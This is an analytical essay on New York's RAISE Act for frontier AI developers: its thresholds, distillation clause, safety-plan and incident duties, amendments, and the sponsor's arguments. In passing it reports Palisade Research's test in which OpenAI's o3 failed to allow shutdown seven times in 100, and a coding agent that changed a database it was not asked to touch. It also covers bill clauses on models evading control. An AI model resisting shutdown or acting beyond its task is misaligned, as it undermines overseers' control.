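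The bill matches almost word for word the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), a bill from that January. The main difference is that Bores left out the Rhode Island provisions on modified copies and on models that a second company had fine-tuned (trained further on additional data). Weil helped design the Rhode Island Senate's version and supported the House version in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025). In his talk to the safety researchers, Bores gave "a lot of credit" to Rhode Island's Senator Victoria Gu and said he was working on a separate version for New York.

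### Who wrote the RAISE Act

The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the RAISE Act, names both Bores and Gounardes as the bill's authors. According to BillTrack50, Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27, 2025, a few weeks after Bores introduced the Assembly version. Bores says he wrote the first draft more than seven months before the Senate version was introduced. These dates support calling Bores the original drafter, but they don't show what Gounardes contributed before introducing the Senate version.

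The RAISE Act's main requirements came from SB 1047. Developers contributed edits, and much of the substance came from promises they had already made. Advocacy groups may also have contributed wording, but this is harder to trace than it was for SB 1047 because New York bills carry only legislators' names.

Bores decided which parts of SB 1047 to keep and which company edits to accept, so he can fairly be called the author of the March 2025 bill. He said Senator Barry Finegold, by contrast, had more or less copied SB 1047 in Massachusetts. "Author" describes Bores's role in the current law less well. The Carnegie Endowment found that after the governor's negotiations, the Act "in many cases" directly copied the text of SB 53, the law Scott Wiener wrote in California after his first bill, SB 1047, failed.

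## What the bill required and what was cut from it, March to June 2025

The bill that Bores introduced on March 5, 2025 is seven pages long, and the version that both houses passed on June 12 is five. The March text, the first print of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), gave large developers four main duties: to write a safety plan, hire an outsider every year to check that they were following the law, report safety incidents, and not retaliate against workers who warned of a catastrophe. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version passed in June dropped the outside check and the worker protection, both of which Bores had called core to the bill in May.

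### Who had to comply

The duties fell only on "large developers", a term that depends on the definition of a frontier model. In the March text, a model could qualify in either of two ways:

- its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation, or
- a developer produced it by knowledge distillation from a model that met the first test.

The bill defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Only computation counted toward these sums, not salaries or data. Because some AI companies own their chips and are never invoiced for a training run, the bill had developers estimate what the computation would have cost at average US cloud prices when training began.

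In May, Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the number of companies covered was still in single digits, or perhaps just into double digits. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the likely ones.

The bill exempted universities "to the extent that" they were doing academic research. Bores thought that academics, unlike companies, had little incentive to skip their own safety plans. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, noted that the exemption did not cover a university's commercial spin-outs. The exemption probably had little effect, since hardly any university could spend $100 million on training. A company that sold all its rights in a model passed its duties under the bill to the buyer.

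### Working through the thresholds

A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million exceeds both the compute and cost thresholds, so it is a frontier model, and its developer has spent enough on it alone to be a large developer. This is true under every version of the bill, except that the June text counted only the cost of the final training run. If $60 million of the $150 million had gone to trial runs and a failed first attempt, the final run would have cost $90 million and the June text would not have covered the model.

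At these prices 10^26 operations cost $50 million, so a model would need 2 × 10^26 to reach the $100 million threshold. If computing prices halved, it would need 4 × 10^26. The cost threshold partly addresses the complaint that a fixed computation threshold will catch ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, because the amount of computation needed to reach it rises as prices fall. It doesn't address the opposite complaint, that a developer who finds a much more efficient way to train a dangerous model spends less and is more likely to fall outside the bill.

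Suppose a firm spends $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model and has spent only $40 million on training in total. The distilled model is a frontier model in every version of the bill, but the firm has no duties because its spending is $60 million below the threshold for a large developer. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, described roughly this case to Bores, who agreed that a company below the spending thresholds could distill as much as it wanted.

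Bores himself gave another example, saying a company could become a large developer by doing twenty distillations at $5 million each. His example narrowly misses the bill's thresholds. The March text required one frontier model costing more than $5 million and a total over $100 million, and twenty models at exactly $5 million meet neither condition. Under the June text, none of the twenty would count as a frontier model, so the company's total would be zero. At $5.1 million each, the total would be $102 million, and both versions would cover the company.

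The March text required only one of a company's frontier models to cost more than $5 million, and a distilled model could count as frontier whatever it cost. The June text counted a distilled model only if it cost more than $5 million. Suppose a company distilled one model for $6 million and 95 others for $1 million each. Under the March text, its total was $101 million, which made it a large developer. Under the June text, only the $6 million model counted, so the company was not a large developer.

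Few companies would build 96 distilled models, so the change probably mattered more to companies that the bill already covered, which routinely distill their flagship models into smaller, cheaper ones. MultiState gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples. Under the March text, if a large developer distilled a frontier model for $20,000, the result would have counted as another frontier model, and the developer would have had safety duties for it. The June text excluded that model.

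On the podcast, released on May 20, Bores said that a distilled model counted as frontier only if the distillation cost at least $5 million. Neither the March text nor the May text of the bill contained that minimum, but the June amendment added it.

He also said several times that the bill's main threshold was 10^26 "parameters", but it is 10^26 operations. A model with 10^26 parameters would be about 200 trillion times the size of one with 500 billion. The bill's text is correct, so he misspoke, which is odd for the person who wrote the definition. Listeners who trusted him would have misunderstood what the bill measured.

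### The DeepSeek clause

Bores said he included distillation in the bill "largely in response to DeepSeek", the Chinese company whose cheap, capable models had startled the AI industry a few months earlier. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's outputs. Distilling a model this way can cost a small fraction of what the original did. Bores argued that without a distillation clause, the bill would cover the first company to develop a dangerous ability but not the companies that copied it.

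Bores said that DeepSeek's V3 would fall outside the bill. The clause on distilled models applied only when the original model had itself passed the main test. By his account, DeepSeek had distilled V3 from OpenAI's o1, which did not meet that test because it had used fewer than 10^26 operations. His claim about o1's operations was an informed guess, since OpenAI had not published a figure. He expected the clause to apply to a later model "like" DeepSeek's, distilled from a more powerful original.

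The second obstacle, which he mentioned only in general terms, was the $100 million a company had to have spent on frontier models to count as a large developer. Labenz recalled a reported training cost of about $6 million for V3. Even if o1 had been a frontier model, one distillation at that cost would have left DeepSeek $94 million short, unless it had spent heavily on other frontier models. The clause covers a rich company that distills on a large scale, but it doesn't cover the low spending that alarmed people about DeepSeek.

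Companies could also avoid the clause in other ways. It covered models distilled from an original that met the main test, but not second-generation copies distilled from those models. The definition of distillation was also limited to "supervised learning", in which a model learns from example answers. A developer could instead have the large model grade the small one's attempts at problems, which is a form of reinforcement learning, and argue that the definition didn't apply. Enforcing the clause against a foreign company would also be difficult, because the attorney general would have to show where the company's training data came from.

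Bores said that a company based elsewhere would come under the bill if it offered a model in New York through an app store. From May, the bill explicitly applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and MultiState thought this would create a national standard in practice.

### What counted as critical harm

The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's frontier model caused or "materially enabled" in one of two ways. The harm had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model's own conduct with limited human intervention. That conduct had to be something that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

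Labenz called the second route "automated crime", and Bores said he would start using the phrase. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to make money, and the agent might then plan and carry out a billion-dollar fraud on its own.

Labenz objected that 100 deaths was not a high threshold, since about that many people die on American roads every day. Bores answered that the two routes exclude ordinary accidents. The word "materially" excludes much more. Bores said a developer isn't liable if its chatbot gives the same overview of a nuclear bomb that anyone could find through Google.

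He also said that the bill didn't require companies to consider cyber risks, because "maybe that ship has sailed." This was only partly right. Unlike California's SB 1047, the RAISE Act did not list cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a separate kind of harm. But breaking into computers is a crime, so an attack that a model carried out mostly by itself could still be a critical harm if it did enough damage. The bill left out attacks by human hackers who used a model as an assistant.

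The June text narrowed both routes. The model now had to act with "no meaningful human intervention", whereas the March text had required only that the intervention be limited. If a criminal had an agent empty bank accounts and approved each batch of thefts, the intervention would be limited, but a court might well call it meaningful.

The June text also changed when a developer would be responsible for harm that a person inflicted with a model's help. Under the March text, the developer would have been responsible if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the June text, a prosecutor would have had to show that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and that a different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

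### The safety plan and the ban on deployment

The bill required a large developer to have a written safety plan before deploying a frontier model. The plan had to describe how the company would reduce the risk of critical harm, how it would test for that risk, and how it would protect the model from theft or misuse, "including by sophisticated actors". Bores said this meant any capable foreign government, and that ordinary corporate security was probably not enough. The plan also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance.

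The company had to publish the plan, though it could black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. It had to show the attorney general the full version on request and keep that version until five years after it stopped deploying the model. It also had to review the plan every year and keep records of its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

The bill's requirements did not specify which tests a company had to run. "We are largely letting the companies grade their own homework," Bores said. The main limit on this freedom was the ban on deploying a model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That ban would also apply to a company whose plan was a sham.

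It is hard to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. Labenz tried to quantify it. If a pandemic like COVID kills 10 million people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one amounts to 100 deaths on average. No developer can measure anywhere near that precisely the chance that its model will help start a pandemic. Testers also regularly find that a better setup improves a model's results, so a poor result may only mean that the test was poor.

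Bores called his own answer "totally unsatisfying". Laws often rely on what a reasonable person would do, and he thought a more exact rule would be out of date within six months or a year. That standard is old and familiar, and courts can apply it to drivers because they have seen so many of them. But for the first few years, courts would have had little to compare an AI developer with except other developers, so the industry's own habits would largely have set the standard.

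### Incidents and penalties

A developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, counting from when it learned of the incident or had good reason to believe that one had occurred. Four kinds of event could qualify:

- a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request,
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights,
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls,
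- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

Bores pointed out that an event counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Without that condition, the first item would cover things that happen every day. Labenz mentioned a friend whose coding agent hit an obstacle and changed a database nobody had asked it to touch. Under the condition, a company would have to report China stealing its code, but not a janitor glimpsing some of it because an employee forgot to log out.

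Labenz also asked about Microsoft, which he recalled had launched its Bing chatbot in India and a few other countries without the safety approval it had agreed on with OpenAI. Bores thought a similar lapse with a much more powerful model might qualify, depending on what the model could do and whether the company had been able to monitor how people used it. The companies would make most of these judgments themselves, within three days, and would have an incentive to conclude that an incident was minor.

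The March list of reportable incidents did not include critical harm itself, so a disaster was reportable only if it also fitted one of the four descriptions. The June text added any "known incidence of critical harm" to the list.

Only the attorney general could seek penalties. In March the maximum was 5 percent of the computation cost of training all the company's frontier models for a first violation, and 15 percent for a later one. The first amendment replaced these percentages with $10 million and $30 million, which raised the maximums for companies that had spent less than $200 million and lowered them for companies that had spent more. The maximum for a first violation doubled from $5 million to $10 million for a company that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, but fell from $50 million to $10 million for one that had spent $1 billion. The companies with the most powerful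 models therefore gained the most from the change. However, fixed sums were simpler, and they let Bores drop a requirement that developers report their total computation costs to the state every year.

### Using a model inside the company

The bill covered models that a company kept for its own staff, and Bores corrected Labenz, who had assumed it did not. The bill defined "deploy" as either using a frontier model or making one available to others. A company therefore needed a safety plan before its engineers could use an unreleased model for general work, and it could not allow that use if the risk was unreasonable.

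The bill made exceptions for training, developing and evaluating a model, and for complying with the law. Without them, a company could not have tested a model for danger until it had shown that the model was safe to deploy. The exception for evaluation covered "the frontier model or other frontier models", but the one for training and development covered only "the frontier model". Under a literal reading, a company that used model A to write code for model B was deploying model A. This matters because AI companies increasingly use one model to help build the next.

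Labenz worried about exactly this. He described a company whose staff use a model with few safeguards to run AI experiments, while the public has access only to something weaker. Bores said that more of the risk was now coming from internal use and that he had wanted the bill to cover it. This may be the clearest case of his technical knowledge improving the text. A legislator who thought of AI models as consumer products would naturally have written a rule about releasing them. (The 2026 replacement, which the New York State Senate published, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.)

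### Open and closed models

The RAISE Act applied the same rules to developers that release a model's weights, such as Meta, and those that keep them private, such as OpenAI with its main models. Every large developer had to consider how people might misuse or modify its model, then decide whether a particular way of releasing it was reasonable.

Labenz argued that this neutral rule would in practice burden open releases more. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for suspicious requests, block users and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, none of which is possible once the weights are published. The publisher can train the model to refuse questions about weapons, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train the refusals away, often cheaply. Labenz imagined Meta in 2026 having to hold back a powerful new Llama model because it had no good way to show that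 an open release was safe. The AI Alliance, a group of more than 190 organizations that promotes open AI development, campaigned against the bill on similar grounds and predicted that it would "deter open source in the state."

Bores replied by asking whether there was any ability that nobody should release openly, such as producing a powerful biological weapon. He argued that anyone who says yes has accepted that there is a limit, and that the bill only required each company to state its own. He also found it "bizarre" that companies asked for rules based on risk and context and then wanted him to ignore the context of an open release.

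He also doubted the bill would change what companies did. As far as he could tell, no existing model came near the threshold, and he hoped any board would already have a policy against causing 100 deaths. If the bill started to shut down open development, the legislature could amend it.

The first reply is good, but it justifies the extra burden on open models without showing that the burden doesn't exist. If safeguards on an open model are easy to remove, an open release is riskier, and a rule about risk should treat it more strictly. The second reply is weaker, because a ban that never changed a company's decision would be pointless. Labenz expected models to be able to give meaningful help with biological weapons within one or two generations, and at that point the bill would have had to change someone's behavior to be useful.

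The text made some allowance for developers who release their models' weights. Its security duties covered only models "within the large developer's control", so nobody had to guard copies on other people's computers. An intentional release of weights didn't count as a safety incident either, since the list of incidents covered only theft, escape and other unintended releases.

The stricter June test for harm by other people gave open developers only limited help. People in the field know that users strip safeguards from downloaded models, so a court could easily find this foreseeable. It would then have to decide whether a different design could have prevented the harm. Labenz suggested one possible design, a model that had never learned virology. If researchers found a reliable way to build such a model, a developer who released an open model without using that method would have a much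 weaker defense.

### Two rounds of amendments

Before the vote, the bill was amended twice in the Assembly, first on May 16 and again on June 9, according to the bill tracker Plural Policy (2025). The New York State Senate printed S6953-A, its counterpart to the first amended version, on June 3. The middle column below follows that text.

| | March (A6453) | May (A6453-A) | June (A6453-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
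| Distilled models covered | At any cost | At any cost | Above $5 million |
| Model's role in a crime | Limited human intervention | Limited human intervention | No meaningful human intervention |
| Third-party audit | Every year | Every year | None |
| Worker protection | Yes | Yes | None |
| Incident reports go to | Attorney general | State homeland security division | Both |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5%, then 15% of total computation cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

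The May version weakened parts of the March bill but strengthened others. It removed an exemption for work that conflicted with a federal contract. It also added requirements that companies test whether a model might "evade the control" of its developer or user, and whether it might become dangerous when run with more computing power. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it has more computation to spend on each answer, so a test at normal settings may understate what it can do. Someone who knew AI testing well evidently contributed to the clause on computing power, whether Bores or a person who sent him comments.

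Most of the June changes favored developers. The March version required a company to have a basic safety plan before it started training that would put it over the bill's thresholds. The June version dropped that rule, so a newcomer could finish its first frontier model before the bill required anything of it. It also dropped a clause that let courts disregard a corporate structure set up to avoid liability, and added one confirming that private citizens could not sue under the Act.

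Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) shows that the Senate also printed its second amended version on June 9 and that both houses passed it three days later, which left little time for anyone to object.

### The audit and the worker protection

The March text required each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor could see unredacted documents. Its report had to identify any violations, recommend improvements, and assess whether the senior staff in charge of safety had real authority. The lead auditor had to sign the report, and the company had to publish it with appropriate redactions.

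Bores compared the bill's audit requirement to SOC 2, a common audit in which an outside firm examines how a technology company protects its customers' data. He noted that the big AI developers already demanded SOC 2 audits from their suppliers. But AI auditing was less settled than the comparison suggests. SOC 2 auditors work from published criteria, while the bill required AI auditors only to follow "best practices", few of which existed for this kind of work.

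Labenz also pointed out that the organizations able to test AI models depend on the companies for access, and said they were already very careful about what they said publicly so as not to lose it. Under the bill, a company would also choose its auditor. Bores agreed that auditors might end up serving the companies they audited, calling this "certainly a real risk", but he didn't want to legislate on it in advance.

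The worker protection covered employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. A company could not punish them for telling it or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was not breaking any law. A worker who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an order, perhaps for reinstatement, and could receive up to $10,000. Bores thought the amount was far too little, "nothing compared to the resources here," but it was standard in New York and he doubted the legislature would go higher.

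On the podcast, Bores said audits were "really core to the bill" and worker protection was "extremely core". In a talk less than two weeks before the Senate's session was due to end, he still listed both among the bill's four requirements. The June 9 amendment removed both.

MultiState reports that the audit had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, but gives no explanation from Bores. The week after the bill passed, an expert group set up by California Governor Newsom recommended third-party audits, calling "transparency and independent risk assessment" essential. Bores told MultiState that his office believed New York labor law already covered most, and possibly all, of the conduct in the worker protection section.

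The June explanation seems to conflict with what he told The Cognitive Revolution in May, when he said that existing law protected people who reported illegal behavior and that the bill would also cover dangers that "might not be explicitly illegal". But the explanation has some merit. Once the RAISE Act banned the deployment of an unreasonably risky model, a worker who reported such a deployment would be reporting something illegal. New York's labor law also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The people who lost the most protection were probably those whom labor law might not treat as employees, such as unpaid advisers.

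No existing law replaced the audit. The attorney general could still ask to see a company's safety plan and sue if the company lied in it, but no outsider would routinely check whether the company followed the plan. The June text also dropped a requirement that the plan be specific enough for an outsider to make that check.

Some accounts of the bill did not reflect these changes. The Assembly's press release of June 13, the day after the vote, still mentioned third-party review of safety plans, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, repeated this in its coverage. The text that passed, the last print of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains no such requirement. It mentions third parties only in passing. For example, companies had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, but no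 third party had a right to see them. Another phrase refers to the safety plan enabling the developer "or third party" to comply with the Act. Since the Act imposed no requirements on third parties, this wording makes little sense and is probably left over from the audit section.

The law firm Cooley was therefore wrong to date the removal of the audit and the worker protection to the 2026 rewrite. A later New York State Senate proposal to require outside verifiers would restore something like the audit Bores gave up in June.

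## How Bores argued for the bill and who joined him, March to June 2025

Bores presented the RAISE Act as a modest request. He joked on The Cognitive Revolution that none of his bills were controversial and that others sometimes failed to see this. Between March and June 2025 he made much the same case to podcast listeners, newspaper readers and AI safety researchers, drawing comparisons to tobacco, oil and ordinary computer security. Some of these comparisons support a stronger bill than the one that passed.

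### Promises already made

Bores's main argument was that the bill only made companies keep their word. In a May op-ed, *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, he and Gounardes wrote that the bill "codifies what some responsible AI companies have already promised to do."

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to say what level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. These promises cover the bill's safety plan and come close to its ban on unsafe releases. But no company had promised to report incidents to New York within 72 hours, or to pay up to $30 million for breaking its promises.

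Bores also said that the voluntary commitments included third-party audits, which overstates what companies had promised. In 2023 they told the White House that independent experts would help test their models before release. Such an expert might try to get weapons advice out of a model, while an auditor checks whether a company followed its own plan all year.

The Seoul promise also let each company decide what level of risk was intolerable. Under the bill, a court could find a risk unreasonable regardless of the level the company had chosen. Because the bill did more than make the promise enforceable, a company that had signed in Seoul could object to it without hypocrisy.

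The bill would change more, and cost companies more, if they were not already keeping their promises. On the podcast, Bores stressed how much companies were already doing, but he wrote in a later op-ed, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, that they had "failed to meet voluntary commitments" and undercut each other on safety.

His account of competition mostly reconciles the two. Suppose two developers would each be willing to test a model for two months if the other did too. If only one tests, it launches two months late and loses customers. Neither can be sure the other will test, so both skip the tests, even though both would rather that both ran them. A company in this position can make a sincere promise and still break it, and a law that binds both companies removes the reason to break it. The argument is weaker when one rival is abroad, where New York would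 struggle to enforce the law, or spends too little for the bill to apply.

The sponsors got some further support in August 2025, when Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. Gounardes and Bores (2025) said in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear* that this showed the "absurdity" of the arguments against their bill. The agreement is decent evidence that big developers can manage this kind of paperwork, but weaker evidence that they are willing to, since the code helps companies show that they comply with a European law that binds them anyway.

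### A floor

Bores also called the bill a floor. He told the podcast that he didn't think it was "the furthest that we should go."

Labenz asked whether Bores would accept a weaker law that required companies to publish a safety plan but did not address whether a release was reasonable. Labenz thought this might keep most of the benefit, since the maximum fine was small for companies this large. Bores replied that the bill was already "the compromise version", after two rounds of edits from developers. He said even the weaker law would have to define a plan, or a company could publish one sentence about building artificial general intelligence and call that its plan.

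That is a good reason to set standards for the plan, but it doesn't explain why the ban on unsafe releases had to stay. Bores used the example of tobacco to argue for keeping the ban.

### Tobacco, oil and homework

Bores said the bill was meant to keep AI companies from repeating what tobacco and oil companies had done. Tobacco companies knew that cigarettes caused cancer and denied it in public, and oil companies knew for decades that their products were changing the climate and denied that too. If a company finds in its own research that a model could cause critical harm, Bores said, "you shouldn't be releasing that model."

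Labenz pointed out that smokers have some choice about smoking, and that the bill left out the AI harms most like smoking, such as chatbot addiction. Bores answered that he used AI every day himself and didn't mean that using it was like smoking. He was comparing how AI and tobacco companies behaved, and that comparison is fair.

The tobacco comparison has a weakness that Labenz didn't raise. Outside scientists could show that smoking was dangerous by comparing smokers with non-smokers, whatever the companies admitted. But outsiders often have little chance to study a new AI model before its release, so the developer's tests may be the only evidence. A rule that takes effect when a company finds a danger also gives the company a reason not to look very hard. The bill partly addressed this by requiring every plan to include tests, although the company chose them.

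The history of tobacco also supports outside inspection, because the tobacco companies did the research and hid the results. Bores's bill required an annual audit when he began using the comparison. He was still using it in early June, and the audit requirement was removed from the bill on June 9.

Three hypothetical cases show where letting companies grade their own homework, as Bores put it, conflicts with a ban on unsafe releases.

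- A company's plan says it will not release a model that gives a novice real help with a virus. The model fails that test and the company releases it anyway.
- A company writes a lax plan, and its model passes every test in it. The attorney general thinks the release was unreasonably dangerous all the same.
- A company writes a very strict plan, misses one of its own targets by a little, and releases a model that most experts would consider safe.

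The tobacco argument applies only to the careless company that ignored its own failed test. The ban on unsafe releases also covers the company with the lax plan, which could end up in court even though it judged that it had fully met that plan. The cautious company, meanwhile, has created written evidence that it missed a safety target, which a prosecutor could use, so a company lawyer who noticed this would advise writing a vaguer plan.

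Bores told Labenz that companies would write their plans "knowing that their homework is gonna be checked." That was mostly no longer true after the audit was removed. The slogan understated what the March bill required, but it fairly accurately described the bill that passed.

### What a SOC 2 audit involves

Bores compared the bill's audit to SOC 2, an outside audit that the big AI developers already require of their suppliers, to show that such audits were not unusual.

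In a SOC 2 review, a supplier writes down its security controls and an accounting firm examines them. One control might be that the supplier cuts off an employee's access to its systems within a day of the employee leaving. The auditor picks a sample of people who left in the past six months, checks when each of them lost access, and reports any who kept it too long. The auditor doesn't usually try to break into the system. A clean report therefore shows that the supplier follows its procedures, and customers have to judge whether they are good enough.

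Bores's audit would have worked similarly. It would have caught a company that promised ten tests and ran six, but it probably would not have shown that all ten were poor tests.

The comparison is a strong answer to the complaint about burden, because a company can hardly call a yearly audit unreasonable while demanding one from the firm that runs its payroll. It is a weaker reason to expect good audits. Suppliers want a credible SOC 2 report because their customers read it and can switch to another supplier. Most of the people who would die in an epidemic are not an AI company's customers, so they can't apply that pressure. Under the bill, the attorney general would have had to apply it instead.

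In his later op-ed, Bores drew on computer security again, writing that New York had "already solved this problem" there with minimum standards and transparency. He probably meant the state's 2017 rule for banks and insurers, which requires them to run a security program and report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the RAISE Act. New York banks still get hacked, so "solved" is an overstatement, but the rule shows that a state can impose such duties without driving an industry away.

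### Getting the benefits safely

Bores describes himself as optimistic about AI in the short term and wary in the long term. He told Labenz that people could be making far better use of existing tools in government and education, and that he looked forward to medical discoveries. He thinks guardrails help people get these benefits.

In a statement on the day the bill passed, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) argued for it by asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. The comparison is easy to grasp but misleading, because a seatbelt protects the person wearing it and the RAISE Act was meant to protect the public from a disaster. The bill would have done almost nothing for a child using a chatbot.

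The May op-ed had a similar problem, in that only some of its evidence was relevant to the bill. Bores and Gounardes cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices reproduce a known biological threat. They also cited an international report on AI safety in which evaluators preferred a model's weapons plans to those of experts with PhDs 72 percent of the time. Critics of the bill argued that the materials for a weapon were harder to get than a plan. But the op-ed also mentioned surveillance in China and scams run from Cambodia, which the bill would not normally have reached.

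They also described the bill's scope loosely, writing that it applied only to companies spending "hundreds of millions of dollars annually" on the most advanced systems. The threshold was a total of $100 million over any number of years. Readers would have thought the bill covered more kinds of harm and fewer companies than it did.

### The case for acting in Albany

Bores agreed that AI rules should ideally be federal. "Come back to me when it is," he said of the federal option. He also invited any member of Congress to take his bill and pass it there.

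In his talk to AI safety researchers about two weeks before the June 12 vote, Bores argued that states mattered in the meantime because they move faster than Congress and pass far more laws. He said a federal bill can take a decade, whereas he had once passed a state bill in four weeks, though he didn't recommend that pace for AI. New York enacted 774 laws in 2023, compared with 27 for Congress.

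That is a ratio of almost 29 to 1, but it exaggerates the difference. Congress often packs dozens of measures into one bill, and much of Albany's output is routine. *Monday Morning Memo* (2025), from the consulting firm O'Donnell Solutions, noted that many bills in the 2025 session were local matters, such as sales tax extensions and the release of parkland for other uses. Bores himself had said on the podcast that most bills pass unanimously or nearly so. The ratio shows that Albany can process a lot of bills, but it doesn't measure Albany's ability to pass a law that Google dislikes.

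The legislature passed the RAISE Act 99 days after Bores introduced it, and Congress would rarely act that quickly. But the amended law does not take effect until January 2027, about 29 months after he wrote the first draft.

He also argued that states allow coalitions that might never form in Washington, because state politics are less entrenched and there are fifty legislatures to try. Academics, researchers and startups had joined actors and unions in supporting California's SB 1047. A month later, an unusual alliance formed in Washington too, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws.

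Bores's most urgent point was about time. On October 31, 2024, Anthropic had called on governments to act within 18 months, which meant by April 2026, and had accepted that states might have to go first. California's expert group had warned that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely." The reasoning is that businesses build on a technology as it stands, and each year it becomes more expensive to change anything underneath them. He added a recent experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down. Seven times, it didn't. (Palisade had run the test 100 times.)

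The window argument can also support waiting, because a law written early may lock in the wrong definitions. Bores answered, as he did on the computation threshold, that the legislature could amend the law. Hochul signed the amended law about a month before Anthropic's deadline, but it would not take effect until eight months after that deadline.

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. In *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) replied that AI "can't be declared 'safe' and then left unmonitored for a decade." The House passed the ban that month as part of President Trump's tax bill. A Senate committee then softened it to let states keep regulating AI if they gave up federal broadband money. Like Bores, Governor Hochul opposed the House version, and she wrote to the Senate's leaders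 to say so, according to WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI*, a report by the Albany correspondent Jon Campbell. She had not yet taken a position on Bores's bill.

### Fifty sets of rules

The standard objection to state laws is that companies could face fifty different ones. Labenz added that, in the usual argument, the resulting delay would let China win the AI race. He said he thought the objection was partly a smokescreen, and Bores said the best smokescreens had some truth in them.

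Bores replied that no state had yet passed a frontier-model law, so the bill had nothing to conflict with. Once a state did pass one, he said, the others could copy it, as he had copied California and Colorado on other subjects. The sponsors were already discussing this in their group chat. Having worked in tech, he knew what compliance involved and thought that "having 1 standard is way better."

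The chat had not yet produced much agreement. In his talk to the researchers, Bores went through eight state bills, with a warning that he had probably got a detail or two wrong:

| State | Main approach | Position around June 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Protect whistleblowers | Session over, not passed |
| Vermont | Risk plans and regular incident reports for high-risk AI and AI that generates text | Not passed |
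| Illinois | Disclose safety plans and what models can do | Came close, not passed |
| Texas | Frontier models, among much else | Frontier part removed |
| New York | Safety plans, audits, incident reports and worker protection | Pending |
| Rhode Island | Make developers strictly liable for harm | Pending |
| California | Protect whistleblowers and build a public computing cluster | Pending |
| Massachusetts | Nearly the same as SB 1047 | Pending |

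A company facing all eight would have had some reason to complain. Bores also told the researchers that fifty legislatures meant fifty chances to pass a law, which was in tension with his promise to industry that companies would end up with one standard. The two claims are compatible if other states copy the first law to pass, which is what he had in mind. But that makes the content of the first law very important, and a state that wants something stronger has to choose between its own ideas and consistency.

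New York soon faced that choice, because California's bill, which Bores had warned might "evolve into something else", became law as SB 53 while the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision. The Carnegie Endowment found that the final New York law "harmonizes directly with existing rules" instead of adding to a patchwork. Bores was therefore right that a second state would follow the first, but California's idea of a minimum standard largely replaced his own.

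### Who joined him

Gounardes, who represents part of Brooklyn, was the most important ally because the bill could not pass without a Senate sponsor. He had already challenged large technology companies with a 2024 law restricting the feeds that social media companies show to children.

Support in the Assembly grew a good deal over the spring. An early official list, the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary*, has 17 co-sponsors, all Democrats, including Micah Lasher, who later ran against Bores for Congress. The list must date from between late March and mid-May, since it mentions the Senate bill but not the first amendment. BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025) has 47 co-sponsors, including the Republicans Keith Brown, Josh Jensen and Mike Tannousis.

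The Senate bill ended up with 16 co-sponsors besides Gounardes, including two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. PRIA's bill tracker page, *New York S 6953*, also lists Jamaal Bailey as a Republican, but he is a Democrat from the Bronx. Bores could fairly say that the bill had sponsors from both parties, although only five of the 65 sponsors in the two houses were Republicans.

Bores cites two "godfathers of AI" as supporters, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, and journalists often give all three the nickname. Hinton and Bengio have both warned that advanced AI could escape human control. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought such fears overblown and had opposed SB 1047. The bill's concerns therefore had serious scientific backing, but the field did not agree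 on them.

Advocacy groups, including the Tech Oversight Project and Encode, did much of the public campaigning. Encode, a youth-led group, had also sponsored SB 1047. Bores said in his talk that some small startups publicly supported the bill too, but he didn't name them.

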